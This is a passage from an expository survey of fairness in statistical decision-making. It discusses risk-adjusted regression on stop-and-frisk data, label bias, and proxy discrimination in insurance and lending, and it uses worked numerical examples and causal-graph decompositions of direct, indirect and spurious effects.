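The second row shows the usual approach, called a "kitchen-sink" regression. It makes the disparity look small because it adjusts for features such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded as a reason for suspicion. These features correlated with race but did little to predict weapons. Adjusting for risk instead makes the disparity larger than it was with nothing held fixed, because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to be armed. By the model's estimate, 2.7% of them had weapons, compared with 1.5% of stopped Black pedestrians and 1.7% of stopped Hispanic pedestrians. If a white pedestrian had a 44% chance of being frisked, doubling the odds would mean a chance of about 61% for a Black pedestrian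 who was equally likely to be armed.

Jung and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial population in which frisk decisions did not depend on race but corresponded poorly to risk. The true odds ratios at equal risk were 1.6 and 1.7. The kitchen-sink regression showed almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression gave estimates very close to the true ratios.

Omitted-variable bias could still affect the estimates, because the data show who was armed only among people whom officers frisked. The estimates assume that people who weren't frisked were as likely to carry a weapon as frisked people with the same recorded features. That assumption would fail if, for example, officers frisked people for giving suspicious answers that the data don't record. When the researchers supposed that an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, the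 disparities remained. Jung and colleagues later sorted the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial make-up of the stops and found similar disparities in each. In the precincts with the fewest white pedestrians, though, an average error of 0.7 percentage points in the risk estimates could have reversed the result. An error of that size would be large, since the typical risk is under 2%, but the finding is still less secure there than for the city as a whole.

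The pattern also appears in California. In *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) examined about 1.5 million stops made there in 2022 and found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people of comparable risk.

Risk is a good choice of L when a decision has one purpose. If confiscating a weapon matters more near a school than elsewhere, officers have a reason to frisk that R leaves out. An analyst can add distance from a school to L, but if that feature also correlates with race, included-variable bias may return. A single figure for the disparity can also mislead. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but the reverse was true at high risk, so which group fared worse overall depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels.

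### Relevant features with an unfair past

A feature that looks like a good reason for a decision, such as an arrest record, may still reflect earlier unfairness. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, point out that arrests depend on where people live as well as on what they do. They cite research in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did.

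Suppose police make an arrest for one offence in ten in a heavily patrolled district and one in twenty elsewhere. Two arrests correspond to about 20 offences in that district and about 40 elsewhere. A judge who treats everyone with two arrests alike satisfies conditional parity given arrests, but treats people from the heavily patrolled district more harshly for the same conduct. If those people mostly belong to one group, holding arrests fixed hides that group's disadvantage.

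Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding the district to a risk model can make this problem worse instead of correcting it. A model that predicts future arrests will rate residents of the heavily patrolled district as more dangerous, because police are more likely to arrest them again. But among people with the same record, those residents have probably committed fewer offences and will probably commit fewer in future. The paper's rule is to drop a feature if, with the other features held fixed, its correlations with the measured outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs. Applying the rule takes some guesswork, since nobody observes the true number of offences. In the paper's simulations, leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of offending only when neighbourhood had a weak effect on behaviour.

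The same problem limits risk-adjusted regression, because its risk estimates depend on an accurate record of Y. The outcome of a frisk is easy to record, since the officer either finds a weapon or does not. True outcomes are hard to obtain in hiring, university admissions and content moderation. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) note in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that designers typically train models on past human evaluations instead. Child protection has a similar difficulty. According to Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, callers to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, report non-white families at a much higher rate than white ones, and the county's screening tool uses data from those calls.

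Salary history causes a different problem, which can arise even when the record is accurate. Suppose a man and a woman are engineers who do the same work equally well, but their old employer paid him $50,000 and her $45,000 because of her sex. A new employer offers each of them 5% more than their last salary, so he gets $52,500 and she gets $47,250. These offers satisfy conditional parity given salary history, but they continue the old discrimination, even if the new employer never thought about sex.

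Choice of department, the relevant feature at Berkeley, is harder to judge. The record of who applied where is accurate, and applicants made the choice themselves. But schools may have steered girls away from the subjects required by departments with more room, and the university decides how many places each department has. Whether to hold the choice fixed depends on which of these causes the university is responsible for.

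### Whose injustice counts

On one view, decision-makers are responsible only for their own conduct. A bank has to assess its applicants accurately and treat those who pose the same risk equally, but it did not create the differences in their incomes, and lending to people who cannot repay would help nobody. On a broader view, a bank that knowingly passes on the effects of an injustice shares responsibility for it, even if others began it.

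Hertweck and colleagues separate the stages at which a difference between groups can arise. People are born with some potential, their circumstances turn it into actual abilities, and tests and CVs then record those abilities more or less accurately. "Life's bias" affects how potential becomes ability, and measurement bias affects how ability is recorded. In an example from the researcher Reuben Binns, women may have worse repayment records than men because lenders gave men more time to pay, which is measurement bias. They may also have worse records because more of them are single parents and find repayment harder, which is life's bias.

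On the narrow view, the bank only has to correct for the lenders' leniency. If single parents really do default more often, the bank may act on that. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the usual reason for correcting measurement bias also applies to the circumstances of people's birth and upbringing. It is unfair to disadvantage people for a misleading record because they are not responsible for it, and they are not responsible for those circumstances either.

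That argument would prove too much if every effect of circumstances were unjust, and theories of justice disagree about which effects are. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them. John Rawls accepted inequalities that come from talent and motivation, as long as social class at birth does not influence them and institutions do as much as possible for the worst-off. Others see no injustice in parents reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the custom is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. So two people can agree on all the facts about a group's disadvantage but disagree about L.

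Hertweck and colleagues use two imaginary cases to reject a natural rule for the broader view. The rule requires demographic parity exactly when groups have the same innate potential and the differences between them come from measurement bias or unjust circumstances.

In one example, discrimination has forced a group to live near polluting factories, so more of its children develop a severe disorder before birth. A prenatal therapy cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. Doctors treat more children in the disadvantaged group, which violates demographic parity. But changing any single decision would either deny a sick child the cure or give a healthy one migraines, so nobody has a complaint.

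In the other case, a flood hits a city and its suburbs. Rescue drones save more people where the population is dense. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, simply because of harmless preferences. A system that maximised the number of lives saved might give the city group ten times the other group's chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances, because everyone needs rescue equally, but they would balance this against the number of lives saved.

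A feature's history cannot settle whether it belongs in L, since the disorder in the therapy case belongs there despite being caused by injustice, while location in the flood case does not, though nothing unjust lies behind it. It also matters what the decision distributes and whether the feature affects anyone's claim to it. The therapy case is the stronger of the two because every patient gets the decision that is best for them, whereas someone who cares only about the number of lives saved would reject the verdict on the flood. But the therapy case is also less like ordinary decisions, because most people who don't get a loan or a job wanted it.

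For such decisions, the two views agree more often than one might expect. Both give reason to distrust arrest records, which misstate what people did, and salaries that reflect an earlier employer's prejudice, which misstate what a person's work is worth. They disagree about real differences in skill or ability to repay that have unjust causes. The narrow view keeps these features in L, while the broader view treats at least part of the resulting gap as something the decision-maker should reduce.

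### Who chooses, and how to choose in order to pass

A firm usually knows better than anyone what a job or a loan requires, but it also has an interest in passing the test. If it chooses the relevant features L itself, it has several ways to ensure it passes.

A feature counted as relevant can itself be the means of discrimination. US lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Jung and colleagues observe that an analysis which adjusted for neighbourhood would have found no racial discrimination, even though lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate. Grossman and colleagues likewise warn researchers about long lists of controls, because adjusting for a feature means accepting that it is free of racial motives.

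Leaving features out of L can also let unfair decisions pass the test. The college that favoured men in one department and women in the other passes if L omits department, because the two biases cancel out. A firm with ten optional features has 1,024 possible versions of L, and it can try them all and publish the one with the smallest gap. If the test holds risk fixed instead, the firm can choose a definition of Y that makes the gap small. For example, if an employer defines success as a good rating from its own managers, any prejudice in those ratings will appear as a difference in "risk".

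Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed that someone without a stake in the result could choose the relevant features. Courts sometimes require an employer to show that a criterion serves a real business need. Hertweck and colleagues expect that choosing a fairness standard may take discussion with the people involved, and a compromise. Risk-adjusted regression limits the choice to features that predict the outcome, but somebody still has to choose the outcome and decide which other considerations to allow. Jung and colleagues would allow another consideration only with a clearly stated rationale.

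It also helps to choose L before anyone has seen the results, and to publish the gap for more than one choice of L. The bank in the example would then have to report a gap of 12 points with income held fixed and no gap with income and postcode held fixed. Its customers could see that its defence depends entirely on counting postcode as relevant, and could ask how much postcode helps predict repayment.

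## How other features stand in for the sensitive one

A postcode can help a bank predict repayment for two reasons. The place itself may matter, for instance because a large local employer is closing. Or the postcode may only indicate which group an applicant probably belongs to, when one group repays less often for reasons the bank hasn't recorded. A model that leaves out the sensitive feature S combines these two effects into one number, but someone who has data on S can separate them.

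### What a model learns when S is missing

Consider an insurer that, like the US car insurers described earlier, sets prices by zip code. Suppose that all its drivers have the same relevant features L, such as age and driving record. Let W be 1 for drivers who live in the city centre and 0 for those in the suburbs, and let S be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. In hundreds of dollars a year, a driver's average claims are

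E[Y | W, S] = 10 + 2W + 6S.

Living in the centre adds $200 for a driver from either group, and belonging to group B adds $600 wherever the driver lives. The $600 could reflect longer commutes that the insurer has no record of, for example, rather than group membership itself causing accidents.

Half of the drivers live in the centre and half in the suburbs. Group B makes up 75% of the drivers in the centre and 25% in the suburbs, so the average of S rises by 0.5 per unit of W.

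Now the insurer deletes S and fits the model again. Its best prediction for a suburban driver is the average claim in the suburbs, which is 10 + 6 × 0.25 = 11.5. For a driver in the centre it is 10 + 2 + 6 × 0.75 = 16.5. The new model is therefore

E[Y | W] = 11.5 + 5W.

The coefficient on W has risen from 2 to 5. In general, if W has coefficient b, S has coefficient c, and the average of S rises by d per unit of W among people with the same L, then dropping S changes the coefficient on W to b + c × d. Here that is 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5. The insurer satisfies blindness, but 3 of that 5, or $300 of its $500 surcharge for living in the centre, comes from the effect of S and not from living in the centre.

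This is omitted-variable bias again, except that the designer removes the feature on purpose. Nobody has to intend the result or guess who belongs to which group, because the fitting procedure produces it automatically. *Insurance pricing discrimination causality and fairness* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which the other features predict sex perfectly and it makes no practical difference whether the insurer uses sex.

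### Averaging S out

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a remedy that keeps W in the model. The designer first fits the model with S included, so that W's coefficient doesn't pick up the effect of S. To make a prediction, the designer averages the model's output over the values of S, using the same mix of groups for everybody. Half of the insurer's drivers belong to group B, so the price becomes 10 + 2W + 6 × 0.5 = 13 + 2W. The surcharge for the centre is back to $200, and the insurer doesn't need to know a customer's group to set a price.

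The same idea works for any kind of model. Write m(l, w, s) for the model's prediction when it uses everything. The blind prediction and the averaged one are

blind: Σ m(l, w, s) × P(S = s | L = l, W = w),

averaged: Σ m(l, w, s) × P(S = s),

where each sum runs over the groups s. Only the weights differ. The blind prediction weights each group by how likely the person is to belong to it, judging by their other features. The averaged prediction gives everyone the same weights.

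Lindholm, Richman and colleagues developed essentially the same procedure for insurers in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022) and justified it mathematically. They illustrate the problem with invented health-insurance data in which 85% of smokers are women, compared with 30% of non-smokers. The table shows expected claims per 100 policies, with the last row calculated from their figures.

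| | Women who smoke | Men who smoke | Women who don't smoke | Men who don't smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex used | 24.1 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
| Sex left out | 22.9 | 22.9 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Sex averaged out | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 |

When the insurer leaves sex out, smokers appear to make 5.3 more claims per 100 policies than non-smokers. When it averages over sex instead, the difference is 1.6. About 70% of the apparent effect of smoking arose because most of the smokers were women, who claim more often in these data.

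The averaged prices would bring in slightly too little money, because they cover about 111 claims and the data contain 112. Lindholm and colleagues propose corrections, and raising every price by about 1% would be enough in this example. A more serious objection is that some customers pay for others. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the traditional standard of actuarial fairness, under which each premium should equal the customer's expected losses. Men who smoke would pay for 20.0 claims but make 16.7, so they might leave for an insurer that is allowed to use sex. Blind prices also make some customers pay for others, and they would overcharge these men even more.

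The procedure also requires data on S, which insurers often lack and customers may not want to give. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network that can learn from data in which some records lack S. On artificial data, the network predicted claims much better than a model trained only on the complete records, especially when S was missing for most people.

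Finally, the method depends on how accurate the model that includes S is. If nearly everyone in the centre belonged to group B and nearly everyone in the suburbs to group A, it would be hard to tell from the data how much of the difference in claims came from the area and how much from the group, so the split into 2 and 6 would be close to a guess.

### Different prices for the two groups

Averaging S out doesn't make the groups pay the same, because drivers in the centre still pay $200 more, and 75% of group B lives there, compared with 25% of group A. The table gives the insurer's yearly prices in dollars.

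| | Suburbs | Centre | Average for group A | Average for group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S used | 1,000 or 1,600 | 1,200 or 1,800 | 1,050 | 1,750 | 700 |
| S left out | 1,150 | 1,650 | 1,275 | 1,525 | 250 |
| S averaged out | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,450 | 100 |
| One price for all | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |

All the drivers have the same L, so conditional parity requires the last column to be zero. The averaged price fails this requirement by $100, which is W's own coefficient of 2 multiplied by the 0.5 difference between the groups' average W. If the insurer may not use S to set individual prices, it can close the gap only by ignoring where people live.

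*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) gives a formula that shows what remains. For two groups, the main term is the square of the gap between their average prices. In hundreds of dollars, the gap when the insurer uses S is 6 + 1 = 7, and 7² = 6² + 1² + 2 × 6 × 1. The 36 comes from S directly, the 1 comes from W, and the 12 arises because S and W push prices in the same direction. Averaging S out removes the 36 and the 12 but leaves the 1. The full formula also has a term for differences in spread, because prices can have the same average in both groups and still fail parity if they vary more in one of them.

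Whether the remaining $100 is a fault depends on whether W is relevant. Lindholm and colleagues contrast two features that correlate with race. A customer's native language has little effect on claims, so the coefficient for language should fall to almost zero once the model includes race. Diabetes raises health costs whatever the patient's race, so it keeps a substantial coefficient. Any group with more diabetes will therefore pay more on average, which Lindholm and colleagues regard as legitimate.

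In a later paper, *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) construct an example in which S adds nothing to the prediction of claims, so there is no proxy effect to remove. The obvious price still fails demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. It fails demographic parity because the one feature it uses has a correlation of 0.1 with S among this insurer's customers. A competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could use the feature freely. The researchers think regulation should not allow a feature at one company and ban it at another for that reason. This is a good argument against applying demographic parity to insurance prices, but it is weaker against conditional parity, because anyone who accepts the feature as a sound basis for prices can include it in L.

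But when L includes zip code, any price set by zip code alone satisfies conditional parity, so checking for conditional parity won't reveal the $300 of the blind surcharge that comes from S.

A proxy effect can even make a price satisfy parity. Suppose living in the centre reduces a driver's claims by $300 instead of adding $200, and everything else stays the same. The blind coefficient on W is then −3 + 6 × 0.5 = 0. Everyone pays $1,150, so conditional parity holds. Drivers in the centre cost $300 less than suburban drivers from their own group, but they get no discount because many of their neighbours belong to the more expensive group. Averaging S out would give them the discount, and group B would then pay $150 less than group A on average.

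Removing a proxy effect and achieving conditional parity are therefore different aims, and neither guarantees the other. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, prove this for demographic parity. Under their definition, a pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it gives the same prices for two sets of customers that differ only in how S is associated with the other features. The blind method fails this test because the surcharge for the centre would drop from $500 to $200 if the two groups were spread evenly over the city, even though no driver's expected claims would change. DeDeo (2016), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, pursues parity instead, showing how to alter predictions so that they carry no information about S while losing as little accuracy as possible.

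### Capacity and use

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) adopts a distinction from the computer scientist Michael Tschantz. A feature's proxy capacity is how well one could work out S from it, and its proxy use is how far a model's output depends on it. These terms are more precise than the common use of "proxy" for any feature that correlates with S.

A model's inputs often contain information about S that the model doesn't use. For example, a photograph of a face reveals a person's skin colour fairly reliably, but a system that analyses faces doesn't necessarily base its output on skin colour. A model may also ignore a feature that would reveal S because other features predict the outcome better.

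In a linear model, the coefficient shows how much the model uses a feature. In a more complicated model, an investigator can change only that feature in someone's file and see whether the output changes. Weerts and colleagues expect this test to expose a recruitment system that marks down CVs containing the word "women's". Skin colour in a photograph is harder to test, because the investigator would need pictures that differ only in skin colour.

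At the insurer, averaging S out doesn't change the capacity of zip code, since the centre still has the same residents. It reduces the use of zip code from 5 to 2, so the model still uses it. A feature that has capacity and that a model uses may therefore be a harmless predictor. Finding both capacity and use is a reason to investigate why the feature predicts the outcome.

### A narrower definition

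The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) answer that question in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* by defining the term narrowly. As Weerts and colleagues explain this definition, proxy discrimination occurs only when a feature predicts the outcome because S influences the outcome, either directly or through something the model can't observe.

A health insurer that charges members of a Huntington's disease support group more would meet this definition. A mutation in a single gene (S) causes the disease, and membership predicts medical costs only because it indicates that someone probably has the mutation.

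Weerts and colleagues give a contrasting example, a recruitment system that judges qualifications by the vocabulary in application letters. Suppose that education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less likely to be religious. The system will then tend to disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary predicts qualifications because of education, not religion, so this isn't proxy discrimination in the narrow sense, though it could still be discrimination of another kind.

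A regression can't always separate the two cases, which are easy to tell apart in the examples because they state what causes what. If the recruiter has no record of education, religion will help to predict qualifications even among people with the same vocabulary, because it provides extra information about their education. The regression will then give religion its own coefficient, and averaging religion out will change the weight on vocabulary as if there were a proxy effect to remove. The definition depends on what causes what, which a causal graph shows explicitly as a diagram.

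Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable features, which is the purpose of averaging S out. The US Federal Reserve has used a stricter definition of a proxy, counting a feature as one only if all of its power to predict the outcome comes from its association with S. By that standard, zip code at the insurer is not a proxy, because it has its own coefficient of 2, even though most of its blind coefficient comes from S.

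### Combinations of features

Several features can reveal S together when none of them does so alone. Weerts and colleagues call such a set a complex proxy, and a single feature that reveals S a simple proxy. They give the example of a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. If the school has 100 older graduates, all men, and 400 younger ones, half of them women, then men make up 60% of its graduates. About half of all older people are men, so neither school nor age alone reveals much about a person's sex. But the school's older graduates are all men, so school and age together reveal their sex.

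Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found a similar combination in a German credit dataset, where every applicant who was single and borrowing to buy a car was male. They look for the smallest set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the model's decision. For one man whom the model rated a good risk, the set included being single and borrowing for a car. It didn't include sex, but among real applicants it could apply only to men, so they classify the decision as biased.

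The combination has perfect capacity in these data, and the model uses it, but that doesn't show that Yahya benefited from being a man. The model might have rated a single woman borrowing for a car just as highly if there had been one. Showing that he did benefit would also require evidence that the combination predicts repayment because of sex.

Lists of suspicious features will miss combinations like these. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson search inside the model for a part of its calculation that correlates closely with S and affects the output. Weerts and colleagues recommend training a second model to predict S from all the inputs together. They advise using the same type of model as the one under examination, so that it can find any pattern the original could use. As with any search through many subgroups, an apparent proxy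 may be due to chance and needs checking on fresh data.

### Measuring capacity

For single features, the usual measures are correlation and mutual information. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, whatever the shape of the relationship. Both summarise the whole population in a single figure, which can hide a feature value that reveals S for only some people.

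Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The strongest proxy for sex was a person's relationship to the head of the household, which scored 0.271. A feature that determined sex completely would have scored about 0.64. Of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands, 19,715 were men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were women, but the score is moderate because other categories, such as "own child", contain many people of both sexes.

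In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a test that responds to the most revealing value of a feature instead of the average. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace. The company funded the research and has patents pending on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

The test divides a feature into its values or, for a quantity such as income, into ranges. It computes the share of people with each value or in each range who belong to a given group, and flags the feature if the largest share reaches a threshold T. The ranges can't be too narrow, since in a range containing one person, that person's group has a share of 100%.

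An obvious threshold would be 95%, but it would treat large and small groups very differently. Let π be the group's share of the population, and let B be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more common the range is among members of the group than among everyone else. Bayes' rule connects them:

odds of membership within the range = B × π / (1 − π).

A share of 95% means odds of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If the group is half of the population, π / (1 − π) is 1, so the range has to be 19 times as common among members as among others. If the group is 3% of the population, π / (1 − π) is 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.031, so B has to be 19 / 0.031, or about 614. A feature could be a very strong sign of membership in a small minority and still pass.

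Sharma therefore fixes B and lets the threshold vary:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

| Group's share of the population | Evidence required by a fixed 95% threshold | Threshold if the required evidence is 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 3% | about 614 | 37% |

Sharma compared the test with five existing measures on artificial data, in which 20% of people belonged to the group and the threshold was 82.6%. In one feature, membership rose steadily with the feature's value. In another, members were concentrated in a narrow middle band. With evidence of 19 in both, the correlation was 0.57 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second, and mutual information was 0.204 and 0.098. The new test gave 0.81 and 0.78, so it rated them about equally revealing. Both scores are slightly below the threshold, so the test would tend to miss features that only just deserve a flag. With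 evidence of 40, both features scored above the threshold.

In the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged China, India and Vietnam, among other countries of origin, for people the census classed as Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information ranked the United States above all of these countries because it also counts evidence that someone is *not* in the group. Nearly 44,000 people were from the United States, and only 1% of them were in the group.

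Evidence of that kind can matter too. Suppose 80% of the population has a certain certificate but nobody in a small minority does. About one in five people outside the minority lack it, so lacking it is only about five times as common in the minority. A test with an evidence threshold of 19 wouldn't flag the certificate as a proxy for the minority, yet an employer who required it would reject everyone in the minority.

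Sharma lets the company that runs the test choose the value of B, so a lender can pick a convenient standard, just as it can when choosing L. US lenders also often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates make a revealing range look less revealing. In Sharma's example, a true share of 95% appears as 86%. Lowering the threshold can compensate for this, but not when the estimate itself uses the feature under test, as it does with zip code, the best-known proxy.

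### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

A lender that finds a proxy usually deletes it and loses the legitimate information it contained. Sharma suggests altering it instead. For example, the length of someone's credit history helps to predict repayment, but a very long history shows that the person is old. If the lender capped the recorded length, the feature would reveal less about age and still help somewhat to predict repayment.

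The general method trains a second model to calculate a correction for each person from their other features. Training favours corrections that lower the largest group share in any range, and penalises large changes. Training requires data on S, but applying the corrections does not. In the artificial data, the method reduced the test's measure of capacity by 35% to 72%. When a flagged feature was a strong predictor, its adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deleting the feature would have lost.

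Sharma also tried the method on Californian census data from 2018, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race", which made up about 12% of the population but at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. The evidence was only about 3, which was the level Sharma required for this experiment. Education would not have been flagged at the level of 19 used in the other experiments. One version of the adjustment cut the category's largest share from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that education contributed.

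Both the test and the adjustment deal with one feature at a time. Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass the test and still reveal S together, and suggests that lenders also compare outcomes between groups. The adjustment has a deeper limitation because its correction depends only on the person's other features, which are also inputs to the lender's model. Anyone who knew how the correction works could calculate and subtract it, restoring the original feature exactly. The full set of inputs therefore contains as much information about S as before, and a sufficiently flexible model could learn to use it.

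## Direct, indirect and proxy effects in causal terms

Whether a feature is a proxy in the narrow sense depends on what causes what, and correlations alone can't show that. An analyst has to make causal assumptions, and drawing them as a graph makes them explicit so that others can dispute them.

### Graphs and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first may influence the second directly, and its arrows never form a loop. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out a direct influence. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) draw Berkeley's admissions with arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission.

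Each variable also has an equation that sets its value from the variables with arrows into it, plus chance. In their simplified Berkeley, S is 1 for men, and L is 1 for a science department and 0 for arts and humanities:

P(L = 1) = 0.5 + 0.2 × S

P(D = 1) = 0.1 + 0 × S + 0.7 × L.

The direct effect of zero means that admissions staff ignore sex. The sciences admit 80% of applicants and the arts admit 10%. Because 70% of men but 50% of women apply to the sciences, the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women. This 14-point gap is the same as the one in Berkeley's six largest departments.

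An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value. This removes the arrows into that variable from the causal graph, replaces its equation with the fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. P(D = 1 | do(S = 1)) is the share of people who would get the decision D = 1 if S were set to 1 for everyone. It can differ greatly from P(D = 1 | S = 1), the share among people who already have S = 1.

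Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, illustrate the difference with an example about job applicants. S here is a past criminal conviction, because some US states prohibit discrimination on that ground. In their invented data, half of the applicants are men, and 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a conviction. The table shows the share of applicants who get a job.

| | With a conviction | Without one |
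|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |
| All applicants, as they are | 5.95% | 5.15% |
| All applicants, if convictions were random | 3.5% | 12.5% |

In the third row, convictions seem to do no harm. But nearly everyone with a conviction is a man, and this employer prefers men. Sex influences both convictions and hiring, so it is a common cause, C. The last row removes its influence by giving both columns the same mix of men and women:

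P(D = 1 | do(S = s)) = Σ P(D = 1 | S = s, C = c) × P(C = c).

The formula is correct only if C includes every common cause of S and D. If the employer's records did not include sex, nobody could calculate the last row.

### Three sources of a gap

A gap between groups can combine a direct effect of S, an indirect effect through features that S influences, and a spurious effect, which comes from common causes. Call the features in between M, whether they belong in L or in W. Write D(s) for the decision a person would get if S were s, and M(s) for the features the person would then have. D(1, M(0)) combines the two. At Berkeley, it is the decision a woman would get if the university treated her as a man but she had applied to the department she actually chose. The usual definitions are

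direct effect = E[D(1, M(0))] − E[D(0)],

indirect effect = E[D(1)] − E[D(1, M(0))].

They add up to the total effect of changing S. To estimate the direct effect from ordinary records, one uses what Judea Pearl called the mediation formula:

direct effect = Σ [E(D | S = 1, m, c) − E(D | S = 0, m, c)] × P(m | S = 0, c) × P(c),

with the sum running over all values m and c.

Berkeley's Departments A and F make an easy case, if one assumes there are no common causes. Had the women kept their own departments but faced the men's admission rates, the two departments would have admitted 19.4% of them instead of 25.2%. The direct effect of being a man is therefore −5.8 points. Changing the women's mix of departments to the men's as well would raise the figure from 19.4% to 44.6%, the men's actual rate, so the indirect effect is +25.2 points. Together they make the full gap of 19.4 points. (That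 two of these figures turn up twice is a coincidence.)

The formula assumes that nothing unrecorded influences any two of S, M and D. Qualifications, which the Berkeley figures leave out, might well do so. If the women who chose Department A were better qualified than the men, the true direct effect could favour men.

If no such hidden cause exists and L contains every feature between S and D, conditional parity given L means S has no direct effect on D at any value of L. If L leaves out some of those features, the remaining gap also includes indirect effects through them. For example, the bank's 12-point gap at equal incomes came entirely through postcode.

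Zhang and Bareinboim published a decomposition in 2018 that adds the spurious part. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, build on it. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, they are

direct: E[D(1, M(0)) | S = 0] − E[D(0) | S = 0],

indirect: E[D(1) | S = 0] − E[D(1, M(0)) | S = 0],

spurious: E[D(1) | S = 1] − E[D(1) | S = 0].

The first two lines measure what would change for the people who now have S = 0. The third compares the two groups as if both had S = 1, so any remaining difference must come from who is in them. In the conviction example, nothing lies between the conviction and the hiring decision, so the indirect effect is zero. The employer hires 5.15% of the people without convictions and would hire only 1.05% of the same people if they had one, a direct effect of −4.1 points. The spurious part is 5.95 − 1.05 = +4.9 points.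 These two effects nearly cancel, leaving the observed gap of +0.8 points.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the causal graph includes. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to the Adult census data, where women are about 19 points more likely than men to have a low income, and attributes about 16 of those points to a direct effect of sex. The 16 points include any discrimination by employers along with every influence that the census did not record, such as career breaks or the outcome of pay negotiations, so they do not measure how any single decision-maker treated women.

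### A fair test that fails

Conditioning on the wrong feature can reverse a verdict. Suppose two groups have the same spread of ability, but their school takes 10 points off the grade of everyone in group B. An employer ignores grades, gives an accurate ability test and hires everybody who scores at least 75. The graph is

S → grade ← ability → test score → decision.

No chain of arrows leads from S to the decision, and the employer hires the same share of both groups.

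A researcher checks conditional parity with grades as the relevant feature. Among applicants with a grade of 70, those from group B have an ability of 80 and all get jobs, while those from group A have an ability of 70 and none do. The hiring outcome is the same at every grade from 65 to 74. The fair test therefore fails conditional parity badly and looks biased against group A, which the school favoured.

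Suppose the employer responds by dropping the test and hiring everybody with a grade of at least 75. People with equal grades now get equal treatment, so conditional parity holds.

| | Ability needed in group A | Ability needed in group B | Hired at a grade of 70 | Conditional parity given grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test | 75 | 75 | None of A, all of B | Fails |
| Grades alone | 75 | 85 | Nobody | Holds |

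A grade is a common effect of group and ability, and holding a common effect fixed makes its causes dependent. Group and ability are independent in the whole population, but among people with the same grade, a person's ability can be worked out exactly from their group. If the researcher held ability fixed instead, the verdicts would swap. The test would pass, and the grades rule would fail because it turns away people from group B with an ability of 80 while hiring people from group A with the same ability.

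### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposed a criterion that handles this case. It calls a variable resolving if S influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. For example, department choice is resolving for anyone who thinks it excuses Berkeley's admissions gap. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if you can follow the arrows forwards from S to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

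The grades rule has the chain S → grade → decision, so it fails unless somebody declares grades resolving, which would mean accepting the 10-point penalty. The ability test has no such chain, so it passes whether or not grades are declared resolving. The criterion still requires a judgement about what is relevant, but it rightly focuses that judgement on how S came to influence the feature.

The criterion is a causal analogue of demographic parity when there are no resolving variables, and of equalized odds when the true outcome Y is the only one. Neither analogue is identical to its statistical version, since S and D may still be correlated through a common cause.

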